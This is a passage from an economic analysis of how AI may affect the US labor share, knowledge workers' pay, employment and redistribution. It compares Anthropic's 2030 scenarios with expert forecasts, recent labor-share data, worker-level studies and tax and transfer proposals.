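| Median household income, after inflation | $83,967 | $83,046 | $85,000 | $87,000 |
| Implied rise in average pay over five years | 8% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

By 2030, productivity is 6 percent higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, but average pay is almost the same because the lower labor share cancels nearly all of the gain. The Anthropic scenarios show the same pattern, although the economists did not use the model behind them. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The overall forecast implies less pay growth than any of the three cases, which could not happen if the answers were fully consistent. A difference of one or two percentage points in the last row therefore means little.

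Forecast household income is almost 5 percent higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Household income includes capital income and government payments as well as pay, so it can grow when pay does not. Economists also expect wealth to become more concentrated. The richest tenth of households owned 71.2 percent of it in 2023, and the median forecast for 2030 is 73.2 percent, or 75 percent with rapid progress. None of these figures covers knowledge workers separately, so the study cannot test the prediction that their pay will lag.

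Economists expect job losses to appear mainly as people leaving the labor force, an outcome that the Anthropic model excludes. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 is 5 percent with slow AI progress and 6 percent with rapid progress. The share of adults working or looking for work is 61.5 percent in the slow case and about 59 percent in the rapid one. Together, these differences mean between 4 and 5 percent fewer people have jobs in the rapid case than in the slow one. In the Anthropic model, employment is about 1 percent lower than without AI in the substantial scenario and 8 percent lower in the extreme one. By 2050, the economists expect participation to fall to 55 percent in the rapid case, and Karger and colleagues attribute the loss of roughly 10 million jobs to AI.

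### Why the experts disagree

Forecasts vary widely within each group, which the medians do not show, and they vary more within groups than between them. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham, who later commented on Anthropic's draft, had argued in 2025 that forecasters instead disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

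That finding raises a problem with how Korinek and colleagues used their survey. They let respondents' views of AI vary but held most of the economics fixed, including the supply of capital and the creation of new work. If experts disagree mostly about the economics, the range of results from the survey is too narrow. The labor share of 55 to 59 percent for the middle half of respondents reflects only their different views of AI within one economic model, so it is not a margin of error for 2030.

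The expert forecasts also have limits. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the questionnaire. The superforecasters mostly earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, which doesn't guarantee that they can predict an AI economy unlike any yet observed. Economists justified their modest growth forecasts mainly by pointing out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. That history is a good reason to doubt a sudden boom, but AI may not spread as those technologies did.

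The forecasts are also becoming outdated. In the slow case, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, agents already matched professionals on two in five of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Economists asked today would probably give the slow case a probability below 39 percent, although the agents' results alone would not change their views on how quickly firms adopt AI.

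Expectations are still worth measuring because people act on them. A student who expects office pay to stagnate may train as an electrician, and an investor who expects high returns may finance a data center. Both choices would ease the pressure on knowledge workers' pay.

### Amodei's warnings

The best-known prediction about white-collar work comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in May 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job.

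Only the extreme scenario resembles Amodei's forecast. Its growth averages roughly 10 percent a year from mid-2026 to 2030, and its unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is near the bottom of his range. No run that Korinek and colleagues published reaches 20 percent unemployment for the whole workforce, even the one in which knowledge workers' pay barely adjusts. The model has no separate entry-level jobs, so it cannot reproduce his claim about them. Economists in the Chicago study expected 6 percent unemployment even with rapid progress.

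In the model, the extra unemployment and the pay gap are temporary. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, Amodei sees a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, because AI may replace human thinking more broadly than earlier technologies did. He also warns of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Such an economy is closer to the long-run models in which machines can do nearly all work than to any scenario for 2030.

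Amodei writes that he issues these warnings to give governments and companies time to respond. He acknowledged to Axios that critics call them hype. His public message had shifted by the spring of 2026, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios paper, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (quoted in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg, 2026). Amodei's five-year prediction runs until May 2030, so it could still come true.

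## What has happened to the labor share and to exposed workers' pay so far

The US labor share has fallen to its lowest level since official records began. But the latest drop came with a jump in prices and profits, and it bears little resemblance to the effect of AI in the Anthropic model. Studies of workers in occupations exposed to AI find almost no change in pay so far, though one large study finds fewer jobs for the youngest workers. These results are consistent with all three scenarios, because the scenarios barely differ before 2028.

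### The official labor share

Workers in US nonfarm businesses received 52.8 percent of output as compensation in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest figure in a series that begins in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November speech in which Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001. The share fell from 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

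The share has therefore fallen by about 11 percentage points in the 26 years since 2000, or 0.4 points a year. (The figure for 2000 comes from an article the Bureau published in 2017, so later revisions may have changed it slightly.) The substantial scenario's fall of 3.9 points is about a third of the decline since 2000, and its pace is a little over twice the average for that period. The scenario looks much more unusual in Korinek and colleagues' own comparison, which uses a smaller historical decline spread over four decades.

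The labor share also equals unit labor costs (what firms pay workers per unit of output) divided by the price of that output. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, unit labor costs in the business sector rose by 1.4 percent and prices by 4.7 percent, so the labor share fell by about 3 percent, or 1.7 percentage points. About half of that fall came in the second quarter, when prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4 percent and unit labor costs at 1.2 percent. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output grew at an annual rate of 43 percent in the same quarter. Crosby reports that total corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first quarter.

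In the Anthropic model, the labor share falls because AI takes over tasks, not because firms raise their prices. If AI taking over tasks were the main cause of the recent drop, productivity should be growing unusually fast, but it grew by 2.2 percent over the year, almost exactly its average since 1947. Hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1 percent.

The official labor share has fallen by about 1.8 points since 2024, the last year before AI in the model. In the model, AI accounts for less than half of that drop in all three scenarios. The exact equations put its total effect by mid-2026 at 0.2 points in the modest scenario, 0.5 in the substantial one and 0.8 in the extreme one.

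In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at a yearly rate of 3.6 percent and unit labor costs fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This suggests that the labor share fell further, unless output prices fell even faster than unit labor costs. The productivity figure is more like what we would expect in an AI boom, but a single quarter is weak evidence because quarterly growth varies widely. During 2025, it ranged from −1.0 to 5.2 percent at a yearly rate in the business sector.

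### Why the official figures are below 60 percent

The model's 60 percent and the official numbers measure different things. The Bureau's quarterly series covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households. Including government would raise the labor share, because most of what government adds to GDP is its employees' pay. But including owner-occupied housing would lower it, because the national accounts treat homeowners as renting their homes to themselves, which adds output but almost no wages.

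Another difficulty is how to divide self-employed people's income between labor and capital. A plumber who owns a van and tools earns a single income from both the work and the equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly compensation as employees in their sector and counts the rest as capital income. If the plumber makes $80,000 from 2,000 hours of work and employees in the sector receive $30 an hour in compensation, $60,000 counts as labor income and $20,000 as capital income. When self-employed people earn more than employees because they are more skilled, this method makes the measured labor share too low.

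A Commerce Department measure is lower still. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 is on track to be the only one since 1929 with a figure below half. This measure covers the whole economy but counts none of the plumber's $80,000 as pay, so it understates what people earn from working.

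Depreciation lowers all of these percentages. In the model, replacing worn-out equipment and buildings takes about 17 percent of output before AI, so workers' 60 percent of gross output is about 73 percent of what remains. If firms shift toward equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, such as computers, labor's share of gross output can fall without leaving owners more to spend.

The model's wage results would be somewhat worse if it started from the official record-low labor share of 52.8 percent. Each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital would then lower the average wage by about 0.9 percent instead of 0.67 percent. By the paper's first-order equations, the average wage in the substantial scenario would still rise, but by 1.9 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

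### Competing explanations of the long decline

Karabarbounis and Neiman's 2014 article, *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, made the decline a central topic in economics. They found that the share of corporate income going to workers had fallen by about 5 percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s, with declines in most countries and industries. They attributed roughly half of the fall to firms replacing labor with capital as investment goods, especially computers, became cheaper.

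This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, which is higher than most estimates. Technology could still be responsible through automation, which also reduces the labor share at lower elasticities, as in the Anthropic model.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, list five groups of explanations, with studies supporting each:

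- **Technology:** Machines become cheaper or take over work that people used to do.
- **Globalization:** Firms move the parts of production that need the most labor to other countries.
- **Market structure:** Large, highly profitable firms that spend little of their revenue on wages gain customers, or firms charge more above cost.
- **Bargaining power:** Weaker unions and stronger employers leave workers with less of what they produce.
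- **Demographics:** Slower population growth, for example, means fewer new firms and more employment at old, large ones, where the labor share tends to be lower.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they have different consequences for pay. Technology that lowers costs can make workers better off even as their share falls. A firm that gains the power to raise its prices or hold down pay takes income from customers and workers without producing anything more. The 2026 profit surge resembles the second case, although one year of data is not enough to establish its cause.

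Andrew Atkeson, an economist at UCLA, argues that much of the measured decline in the labor share comes from accounting changes, mainly in the treatment of intellectual property. US statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and revised the earlier data to match. Previously, they had treated this spending as a cost of production and left it out of final output. Suppose a company pays its workers $64 out of $100 of measured output, and statisticians then reclassify $7 of its research spending as investment. Measured output rises to $107 and pay stays at $64, so the labor share drops from 64 to about 60 percent, although nobody's income has changed.

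The effect grows as companies spend more on software and research, so it can produce a downward trend in the labor share as well as a lower level. It will also affect data on AI companies, which spend heavily on both. Atkeson's objection is a good reason to distrust precise claims about the decline since 1980. It is less helpful in explaining the recent drop, because the labor share fell 1.7 points in one year while prices and profits rose sharply.

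### Can a falling labor share raise pay?

Autor and Kausik argue that the fall in the labor share has been good for wages. Wages can be highest at a labor share between zero and 100 percent, because workers receive nothing at zero, while at 100 percent production uses no capital and output may be so low that workers would be better off with a smaller share of a larger total. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

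They fit a standard production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries from 1995 to 2021 to find out which side of that point real economies are on. They conclude that the labor share in all twelve countries is above the level that would maximize the wage. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labor share raises the wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth over the period. In the other countries the labor share rose slightly, which by their estimate held wages back.

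In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls by between 6 and 7 percent. By this estimate, that fall would raise the average wage by about 16 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in the Anthropic model. Autor and Kausik hold capital per worker fixed when they calculate the effect, so their estimate does not depend on how many tasks AI automates or how much it saves on each.

The estimate is also hard to rely on because the direction of the wage effect can depend on the unit used to measure capital. The formula roughly multiplies the labor share by the logarithm of capital per hour worked, then subtracts 1. The result for the United States implies about $180 of capital per hour, which has a logarithm of 5.2 and gives a large wage gain. In thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.18 per hour, which has a logarithm of −1.7, and the main part of the formula then gives a wage loss of about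 2 percent for each 1 percent fall in the share. A change of units shouldn't reverse an economic effect. The correct scale would have to come from the data, but the regression fixes that part of the equation in advance.

Their general point still holds despite this problem, because in nearly every model of automation pay can rise while the labor share falls. But if the share falls because firms gain market power or capture income in other ways, they expect wages to fall with it. Their estimates are for the average worker, and they note that pay in some sectors could fall while the average rises.

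### Pay and jobs in exposed occupations

National figures reflect the effects of AI along with everything else that affects the economy. Studies of individual workers can isolate AI's effects better because they compare people whose work AI affects with similar people whose work it doesn't.

The most precise results on pay come from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours, and compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with workers who had not, before and after the chatbots appeared. They also compared workers whose employers encouraged the tools with workers whose employers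 didn't.

The study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent in either direction. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, and little of that saving reached their pay. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long projects. Because the study compares users with non-users, it could also miss changes that affect everyone in an occupation. If AI lowers the price of translation, for example, translators who never use it lose income too.

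AI may affect starting pay sooner than existing employees' pay, since employers can offer a new hire less without cutting anyone's salary. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed, citing the Danish research and a 2025 study by Azar and co-authors.

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to that of people the same age in less exposed ones. This estimate, from the August 2025 draft, controls for changes that affect a whole firm, such as a company-wide hiring freeze. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

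The losses were larger in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate work than where they use it mainly for assistance. Pay changed much less than employment. This matches the Anthropic model, in which pay adjusts slowly, but the model has no age groups, so it cannot explain why the loss would fall on newcomers. One possible reason is that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience.

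The decline may have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The comparison within firms removes only some of this effect, because a company can stop hiring junior programmers for reasons that don't apply to its other staff. The decline also began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few firms regularly used such tools. ADP's customers may differ from other employers, too.

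Massenkoff and McCrory's March 2026 research note from Anthropic, which supplied the model's measure of exposure, is more recent and covers the whole labor force. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but they saw tentative signs that firms had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Such a slowdown may not show up in unemployment figures, because a graduate who fails to get an office job may take another job or stay in education.

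A large effect on young workers can be a small effect on their occupation as a whole. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 6 percent of an occupation's jobs, losing 13 percent of their jobs reduces the occupation's total employment by less than 1 percent. That loss would hardly show up in national statistics, but it would matter a great deal to graduates looking for work.

### Why small effects fit every scenario

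Korinek and colleagues offer two interpretations of the muted effects so far. The economy may be on the modest path, where AI's effects remain small, or at the very beginning of a path that later changes work and pay profoundly. Current data cannot distinguish between the two because the scenarios share the same starting point.

In the model, AI has raised the average wage in mid-2026 by between 0 and 0.2 percent compared with an economy without AI, depending on the scenario. Even the Danish study, with its detailed records, could not have detected an effect that small. Between 0.3 and 0.8 percent of knowledge workers would have to move to other occupations.

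A study that finds no effect on pay in 2024 or 2025 is evidence against claims that AI had already lowered office workers' pay substantially by then, but not against the extreme scenario. The loss of jobs among young workers is not strong evidence for the extreme scenario, since even the modest one involves some movement out of knowledge work.

### What would separate the scenarios

Korinek and colleagues chart the labor share and wages for each year but print numbers only for 2030. Solving their equations, assuming full employment, gives approximate values for earlier years. The last row shows the published results.

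| Labor share | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Start of 2027 | 59.8% | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 59.7% | 58.7% | 56.1% |
| Start of 2029 | 59.6% | 57.7% | 51.2% |
| Start of 2030 | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The labor share already differs slightly between scenarios in mid-2026 because they start with different automation shares and reinstatement ratios. By the beginning of 2028, it has fallen by a further 0.1 points in the modest scenario, 0.8 in the substantial one and 3.1 in the extreme one.

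Other factors can move the official labor share by about as much as the scenarios project through 2027. It fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, more than it falls in the substantial scenario over the next year and a half. In the extreme scenario, it falls by about 2 points a year through 2027, only slightly faster than the 1.7 points it fell over the past year. A drop by early 2028 would therefore not be enough to show that any of the scenarios was under way. During 2028, the share falls by about 5 points in the extreme scenario, which would be hard to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

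Other results separate the scenarios earlier.

| At the start of 2028 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth during 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | about 7% |
| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | +0.3% | +0.4% | +0.9% |
| Knowledge workers who need to leave the group, in addition to those in mid-2026 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Knowledge workers' pay, relative to all other workers' pay | about −0.5% | about −2% | about −8% |

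The first three rows again assume full employment, and growth in the extreme scenario would be somewhat lower with unemployment included. The last row is a rougher estimate. It starts from the pay gap that would appear if nobody changed occupation and pay adjusted immediately, which is 2, 7 and 21 percent in the three scenarios. The gap is smaller when workers change occupation and employers are slow to adjust pay. The estimate assumes that these two effects reduce the gap by the same proportion in 2028 as in the published results for 2030.

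The average wage is almost useless for telling the three scenarios apart, because it differs by less than 1 percent between them at the start of 2028, and inflation alone can move real pay by more than that in a year. The gap in pay between knowledge workers and everyone else is more informative, since inflation affects both groups. If other workers' pay grew about 8 percent more than knowledge workers' pay between mid-2026 and early 2028, the extreme scenario would become much more credible. A 2 percent gap would be harder to interpret, because a change in who is employed can produce one. For example, if companies stop hiring low-paid graduates, average pay in knowledge work rises even if nobody gets a raise.

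Rapid GDP growth would be the most visible sign of the extreme scenario, but data center construction and the business cycle can also raise growth for a while. Productivity growth well above 2 percent for several quarters, a fall in the labor share without a surge in prices, and lagging pay for knowledge workers would together be better evidence of automation. The mid-2026 figures don't show this pattern, since productivity growth was ordinary and prices rose much faster than labor costs.

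The modest and substantial scenarios take longer to tell apart. At the start of 2028, their labor shares differ by 1 point and their average wages by about 0.1 percent. A year later, the labor shares differ by 2 points, and GDP has grown by about 4.3 percent during 2028 in the substantial scenario, compared with 2.3 percent in the modest one. Wage and income data are therefore unlikely to distinguish the two scenarios before 2029, though direct measures of AI use might do so sooner.

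## Who gains, who loses, and how the gains could be shared

In the extreme scenario, AI adds enough income to compensate every group that loses, but compensating them would take annual transfers of about 9 percent of GDP. Economists disagree about how hard these transfers would be to carry out, who should pay for them and what form they should take.

### Gains and losses as shares of GDP

Suppose GDP on the no-AI path in 2030 is 100. Labor receives 60, split by share of jobs into 37.4 for knowledge workers and 22.6 for all other workers. The table applies the income changes that Korinek and colleagues publish for knowledge workers, labor as a whole and capital. Income for all other workers is total labor income minus knowledge workers' income.

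| Income in 2030, if no-AI GDP is 100 | No AI | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers | 37.4 | 35.7 (−1.7) | 25.8 (−11.6) |
| All other workers | 22.6 | 25.1 (+2.6) | 34.5 (+11.9) |
| Owners of capital | 40.0 | 47.6 (+7.6) | 72.6 (+32.6) |

In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers lose 11.6 points, other workers gain about as much, and owners of capital gain almost three times as much. Workers as a whole end up with 60.3 points, or 59.8 when calculated as the labor share times GDP, so their total income hardly changes.

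To restore knowledge workers' income to 37.4, the government would have to transfer 11.6 out of a GDP of 132.4, or 8.8 percent. Korinek and colleagues round this to 9 percent and compare it with the combined share of GDP spent on Social Security and Medicare, the federal programs that pay for pensions and older people's health care. Because GDP is a third larger in the extreme scenario, the transfer would be about a third larger in dollars than programs that took the same share of no-AI GDP. If no-AI GDP is $33.56 trillion, as Brown (2026) charted for Axios in *How AI might reshape the economy*, the transfer would be $3.9 trillion a year at 2025 prices.

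Korinek and colleagues write that this transfer would leave the rest of the economy "more than 20 percent ahead". By their own figures, it would be about 50 percent ahead, rising from 62.6 to 95 after paying for the transfer. The lower number may come from subtracting the loss from the rise in GDP (32.4 − 11.6 = 20.8), but that rise is already net of the loss. If owners of capital paid for the whole transfer, it would take 36 percent of their additional income, or about half of that income after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

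The 9 percent also overstates the loss to people who started out as knowledge workers, because it leaves out what some of them now earn in other occupations. Of the 11.6 points, about 5 are the lost pay of people without work, and about 3.4 are pay cuts for those still in knowledge jobs. The remaining 3.2 are the former pay of people who moved to other occupations, where they now earn about 4.2 points. Subtracting that new income leaves a loss of about 7.4 points, or 5.6 percent of GDP. The loss would be about 6 percent if the movers earned 15 percent less than their new colleagues.

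The same calculation for the substantial scenario gives a transfer of 1.6 percent of GDP, or about 0.5 percent after counting what movers earn. Owners of capital gain more than four times what knowledge workers lose. Compensation would be much harder to finance under so-so automation, where it would take 84 percent of the added GDP.

### How far can the labor share fall before workers lose?

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues that people worry too much about the labor share and too little about growth. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* is his summary of a paper with the same title. Workers as a group are no worse off as long as the labor share stays above a break-even level:

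break-even labor share = 60% × (GDP without AI / GDP with AI).

If the share falls below that level, the transfer needed, as a percentage of GDP, is the difference. Tabarrok looks ten years ahead and assumes that output per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. His rule gives the following results.

| Growth with AI, per year | GDP after ten years, relative to no AI | Break-even labor share |
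|---|---|---|
| 3% | +10% | 54% |
| 5% | +34% | 45% |
| 10% | +113% | 28% |
| 15% | +232% | 18% |

Tabarrok applies the rule to three views of AI. A pessimist in the style of Acemoglu expects 2.1 percent growth and a labor share of 56.6 percent, which would require a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP. An optimist who expects many new human tasks foresees 4.1 percent growth and a labor share of 51.4 percent, which would require no transfer. In the third view, which he associates with Amodei, AI displaces three quarters of labor income and the labor share drops to 22.9 percent. With 10 percent growth, the transfer is still only 5.3 percent of GDP. The worst combination is a large fall in the labor share with ordinary growth.

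Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, replied to the Anthropic paper and found that it confirmed his point. In the extreme scenario, the labor share at which workers as a group break even in 2030 is 60/1.324, or 45.3 percent. The actual share is 45.2 percent, so they need almost no compensation as a group.

That result depends heavily on the supply of capital. In the rerun of the extreme scenario with a capital supply elasticity of 1, the labor share is 41.2 percent and the break-even share is 49.5 percent, so workers as a group would need a transfer of about 8 percent of GDP to break even. The economy still grows very fast in that run, so growth alone does not guarantee that the necessary transfer is a small share of GDP.

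Tabarrok used the code behind the scenario explorer to extend the scenarios to ten years. He reports that only the modest scenario would then require a transfer to workers as a group. Solving the paper's equations for the start of 2036, with full employment, gives a slightly better result for workers. Labor income exceeds the no-AI path by 2 to 3 percent in the modest scenario, about 14 percent in the substantial scenario and about 50 percent in the extreme scenario. The disagreement about the modest scenario may come from the baseline. Output per worker grows by 1.67 percent a year on the model's no-AI path, and a small gain over that path can be a loss relative to one that grows by 2 percent.

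Both calculations use the model beyond its intended purpose. It leaves out robots, and ten years is long enough for them to take over some of the physical work that supports wages in these runs.

### Does a transfer of this size have a precedent?

Knowledge workers lose even if workers as a group break even. Korinek and colleagues write that transfers on the scale needed "in response to technological change have no precedent", and that compensation for past displacements, such as the regional damage from Chinese imports, mostly did not happen automatically. Tabarrok considers this too pessimistic. He argues that retirement and entry would shrink the problem, that tax changes could replace some of the transfers, and that governments have moved large sums quickly before.

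He points out that when an accountant retires, a young person can choose nursing instead of accounting, so nobody has to retrain or become unemployed. (The model counts registered nurses as knowledge workers, so an electrician would be a better example.) He concedes that this does little by 2030 but expects it to matter over ten years. It could matter sooner in the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues assume that about 5 percent of employed people leave the labor force each year. At that rate, about 16 percent of knowledge workers would leave between mid-2026 and 2030, while the substantial scenario requires knowledge work to shrink by only 4.8 percent. The extreme scenario requires it to shrink by 23.4 percent, which is more than these departures could achieve even if employers replaced nobody who left.

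Young people entering an occupation or a region also help it recover, but this doesn't help those who lost their jobs. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) summarizes research by David Autor and others on US regions exposed to Chinese imports. The research found that employment in these regions generally recovered in full, but almost all of the recovery came from new people entering their labor markets, and very little from displaced workers finding jobs again.

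Tabarrok proposes cutting taxes on labor and raising the same revenue from consumption. He argues that in the long run, workers' share of consumption is about equal to their share of GDP. At a labor share of 45 percent, each dollar of tax moved from labor to consumption would save workers a dollar in labor tax and add 45 cents in consumption tax, a net gain of 55 cents. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would therefore give workers 2.75 percent of GDP.

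Much of that relief would go to people who don't need it. In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers earn only about 43 percent of labor income, so they would receive about 1.2 percent of GDP, compared with the 9 percent they need. Electricians and construction workers, whose pay would have risen by a third, would receive the rest. People without work would lose, because they would pay the consumption tax but save no labor tax. Tabarrok accepts that they would still need payments. Federal payroll taxes, which he suggests cutting, now raise about 6 percent of GDP but would raise closer to 4.5 percent at the extreme scenario's labor share, so the swap would also have to include some income tax.

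Tabarrok cites two precedents. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners a one-time settlement of roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolition. Neither was a response to technological change, so they do not contradict the claim as Korinek and colleagues worded it. The British payment went to a wealthy and politically powerful group, and Parliament had to approve it only once, whereas knowledge workers would need nearly twice that share of GDP every year.

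The 2020 figure is a better precedent for supporting people who lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario, replacing half the pay of everyone AI leaves unemployed would cost about 2.5 percent of no-AI GDP, almost exactly what the United States spent in 2020. Compensating people who keep their jobs at lower pay would be new.

### Who owns the capital

In the extreme scenario, whether a household becomes richer depends on how much capital it owns. The Anthropic model computes capital income but doesn't include households that own capital, so it can't show who receives that income. If knowledge workers owned 62.4 percent of all capital, in line with their share of jobs, they would gain about 20 points of no-AI GDP as owners and lose 11.6 as workers, so they would need no compensation.

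Actual ownership is far more concentrated. The richest tenth of US households held 71.2 percent of household wealth in 2023, according to the Chicago Fed's forecasting study. If the additional capital income were divided the same way, those households would receive about 23 of the 32.6 points, and the rest would share about 9. Household wealth includes homes, which are more widely owned than company shares, so the division would probably be more unequal than this.

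The accountant from the earlier example would earn $63,600 in 2030 without AI and $56,300 in the extreme scenario. The net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, so each $100,000 of savings earns an additional $1,800 a year. The accountant would need about $400,000 in savings to make up for the lower pay, or about $3.5 million to make up for losing the job altogether.

Unequal ownership of capital creates more income inequality when capital receives a larger share of total income. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital's share in developed countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent, which limited how much income inequality unequal ownership could directly produce. Suppose the richest tenth receives 71.2 percent of capital income. If capital's share rises from 40 to 54.8 percent, the capital income of the richest tenth rises from 28 to 39 percent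 of all income, even though ownership is no more concentrated.

Some owners also live abroad. Foreign investors' earnings in the United States count toward US GDP, but American households receive only the part that the government collects in taxes.

### What happens to tax revenue

The US government taxes labor more heavily than capital, so a falling labor share could reduce revenue just as more people need support. For example, a 25 percent tax on labor income raises 15 percent of GDP when the labor share is 60 percent, but 11.3 percent at the extreme scenario's share of about 45 percent. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proves that the most a government can raise from labor taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100 percent.

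One proposal is to rely more on consumption taxes. A consumption tax with a constant rate has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. It reaches people who live off their capital, but it does not change the reward for saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

In a more distant future, autonomous AI systems might use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting from a growing stock, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. These results describe economies in which machines do nearly all the work, so they are a better guide to the direction of tax policy in 2030 than to specific rates. According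 to the disclosure with *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek held an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic had no input.

Dynan and colleagues estimate effects on the federal budget over 30 years. They start from a Congressional Budget Office projection in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent.

| Scenario | Added productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the added income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, in points of GDP |
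|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 |

Productivity growth rises twice as much in the last scenario as in the others, but debt falls no more than in the two scenarios before it. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects 15 percent of added income that goes to capital, and 25.9 percent of added income that the richest fifth earn from a mixture of labor and capital. If the added income in the last scenario came from that mixture instead, debt would fall by 94 points.

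They warn that much of the improvement may not materialize. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal programs growing more slowly than the economy. Retirees' benefits, for example, would fall behind workers' incomes. Congress has usually kept revenue and much of spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so it might well spend the savings.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, reaches a much less alarming conclusion in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. It calculated how far the labor share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped below its starting level. The share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent after one year, 47 percent after two and 21 percent after ten.

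This test is easy to pass, because revenue can stay above its starting level and still fall far behind the economy. ITIF's figures imply growth of about 4.5 percent a year, which must include inflation, so revenue could also pass while its purchasing power falls each year. In the Anthropic model, the labor share falls even with full employment, contrary to ITIF's argument that the share will hold up because displaced workers will find new jobs.

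But ITIF ignores the tax that the government would collect on the additional capital income. In the extreme scenario, 14.8 percent of GDP moves from labor to capital. The government would lose 2.5 percent of GDP at ITIF's labor tax rate of 17 percent and regain 2.2 percent at the 15 percent rate that Dynan and colleagues assume for capital, for a net loss of 0.3 percent. If the lost labor income had been taxed at 25.9 percent, the net loss would be 1.6 percent of GDP. By this rough calculation, the tax base would not collapse by 2030, and a transfer of 9 percent of GDP would strain the budget far more than the lost revenue.

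### Support for people who lose work

Anthropic (2026) published its own proposals in June, three months before the scenarios paper. Its Economic Policy Framework ties them to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for every American; wage insurance; training grants; easier licensing; tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
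| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; help for workers in the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
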